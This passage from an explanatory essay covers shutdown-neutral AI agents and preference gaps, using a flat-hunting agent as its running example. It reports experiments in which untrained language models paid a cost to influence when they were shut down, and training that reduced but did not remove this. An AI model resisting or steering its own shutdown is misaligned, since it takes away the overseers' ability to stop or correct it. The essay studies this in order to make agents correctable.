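Choosing at random could also be a sign of indifference, so the small-improvement test is needed here too. An indifferent agent would stop randomising as soon as one of the coins became more valuable. In a further experiment, Thornley and colleagues kept one coin at 1, varied the other from 0.01 to 100 and left out the division by m that normally evens out the rewards. When the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, the agents still chose the less likely length at least about 11% of the time on average. Thornley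 and colleagues trained new agents for each value, so the result shows that the training still works when the rewards are unequal, not how an agent responds to a small improvement. To show that an agent has a gap rather than a tie, an experimenter would have to change a coin's value after training and watch the same agent.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the pattern carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 they had not seen. They also fine-tuned a language model on written versions of the mazes with five possible answers, two of which it should each choose half the time. They scored neutrality from 0, when the agent always chooses the same length, to 1, when it chooses both lengths equally often. The neural networks scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm, and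 the language model scored 0.96.

The networks also collected a larger share of the coins available in their chosen time than networks with an ordinary reward, by 11% and 18%. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the first group from memorising the training mazes. Training an agent to have a preference gap therefore need not make it worse at choosing between options it is supposed to rank.

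A post on LessWrong about the same research, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, adds a more demanding test, in which language models could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happens. A model that does not care about the timing should never pay. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. This is progress, but an agent that acts on these probabilities would still pay in roughly 23% to 30% of cases. A flat-hunting agent that behaved like this would regularly pay fees to swap A for B, which is the behaviour that a money pump exploits.

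### What a trained gap costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that agents trained to be neutral about how long a game lasts can perform much worse than ordinary ones. Suppose a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent needs five moves to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both, while a neutral agent presses it in only half of its games. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because the score compares each agent only with the best it could have done in the game length it chose. Even if the longer game offered a thousand coins, the neutral agent would still choose the shorter one half the time.

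Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They reject it because an agent that maximised it would always choose the longer game, the preference they want to remove. They accept this loss for the sake of safety, but Thorstad doubts that the danger justifies it.

Whether the renter loses anything when the agent has no preference depends on whether she has one. If the agent has no preference between A and B because she has none, a coin toss leaves her no worse off by her own standards. But suppose a developer had trained it to have no preference between any central flat and any spacious one. It would then toss a coin between the (9, 5) flat and B, although she prefers the (9, 5) flat. Half the time she would get B, which at a weight of 0.5 is worse for her by 1.0, or 100 euros a month.

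In the shutdown experiments, Thornley and colleagues train agents to have a gap of this broad kind, so an agent should never come to prefer the longer game, however many coins it offers. The renter's gap is narrow, and she prefers A once it is discounted by more than 80 euros. The researchers could also specify exactly which outcomes their agents should leave unranked, because anyone can count the moves in a game. Nobody can determine the renter's range of weights that directly. The experiments are good evidence that developers can train an agent to choose at random between types of outcome they have picked in advance, but training an agent whose gaps match those of a particular person is much harder.

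The gap may also be hard to keep. The agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time, so further training on that reward would presumably teach a neutral agent to do the same. A provider that trained its flat-hunting agent to increase the number of signed leases could close the renter's gap in the same way, without anyone deciding that central flats are better. The provider would have to repeat the tests after each update to find out whether this had happened.

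### The Parity Model

At Oxford, Ruth Chang and the robotics researcher Nick Hawes are leading an effort to build AI systems that recognise hard choices and hand them back to people. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes the work in *The Parity Model* as a one-year project with simplified "toy" models, funded by a British government grant for AI safety research. The team also includes engineers, a benchmarking specialist and the logician Kit Fine.

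In the part of the project about recruitment, a rule-based system compares candidates on criteria that the employer has set. When two candidates are on a par, the system flags the choice, and the people hiring say which values matter most for this job. Their answer decides between the candidates and changes the algorithm for later choices.

The last step fits Chang's view that people commit themselves in hard choices, which is also her reason for wanting machines to stop and ask. The step is risky if the people hiring picked a candidate without committing to anything. Suppose a manager takes the candidate with more experience because she has to fill the post by Friday. If the system records this as a commitment to experience, it will rank later candidates by a value she never adopted. It should ask her whether she means her choice to apply next time, as a renter's agent should after the renter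 picks B.

The other part is a prototype app that uses a language model to help with personal choices. The user describes a choice, and the app works out whether it is hard, goes through the values involved and asks the user for possible commitments that could settle it. For the renter comparing two listings, this could lead to a useful conversation about living near the centre. But the app first has to tell a hard choice from one where she lacks information or has not thought for long enough, and the kidney results give little reason to assume that a language model can do this without special training.

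Oxford's Faculty of Law reports no results from either prototype. It mentions a separate early-stage project, led by Bryce Goodman, to build personalised algorithms that help senior American and British military commanders recognise hard choices. Goodman has argued that AI cannot and should not resolve such choices.

### Asking about a risk and asking about a choice

An agent may stop before signing a lease because the lease is expensive to get out of, or because the principal does not rank the flats. Either reason can be present without the other.

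| What the agent is about to do | Is it costly to undo? | Do her values settle it? | What it needs from her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent the (9, 5) flat for a year, rather than B | Yes | Yes | Approval |
| Rent A or B for a year | Yes | No | A choice between the flats, and approval |
| View a flat on Tuesday or on Wednesday | No | No | Nothing, if it has permission to pick |
| Reserve A+ instead of A, with free cancellation | No | Yes | Nothing |

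A spending limit deals only with the risk. If the renter authorises any lease up to 1,000 euros a month, her agent may be able to sign for either A or B within the limit, but the limit doesn't determine which to take. She has to say separately whether the agent may choose between them.

Asking for her final approval does not solve this either. Suppose the agent settles on A and asks, "May I sign this lease?" She can refuse a lease with bad terms, but she is not told that B was just as defensible. She will probably say yes, as most people do with a preselected option, and the agent may then record that she prefers A. If her values do not settle the choice, the request for approval should name B as well.

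The agent could also make the reverse mistake of treating her choice of a flat as approval of terms she hasn't seen. If she chooses A over B on Monday, she has settled which flat she wants, but if the landlord adds a service charge on Tuesday, the agent needs her approval again. It may also have to reopen the choice, since a large enough charge would make B better at every weight she accepts.

So the number of questions an agent asks is also a poor measure of whether it recognises open choices. A cautious agent might ask before every payment and still decide by itself which option to pay for. Developers could learn more by changing one thing at a time. If they make the lease free to cancel, an agent that asked only because of the risk should stop asking. If they instead take 90 euros off A's rent, A beats B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and an agent that follows her preferences should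 stop asking which flat she wants but still ask before it signs.
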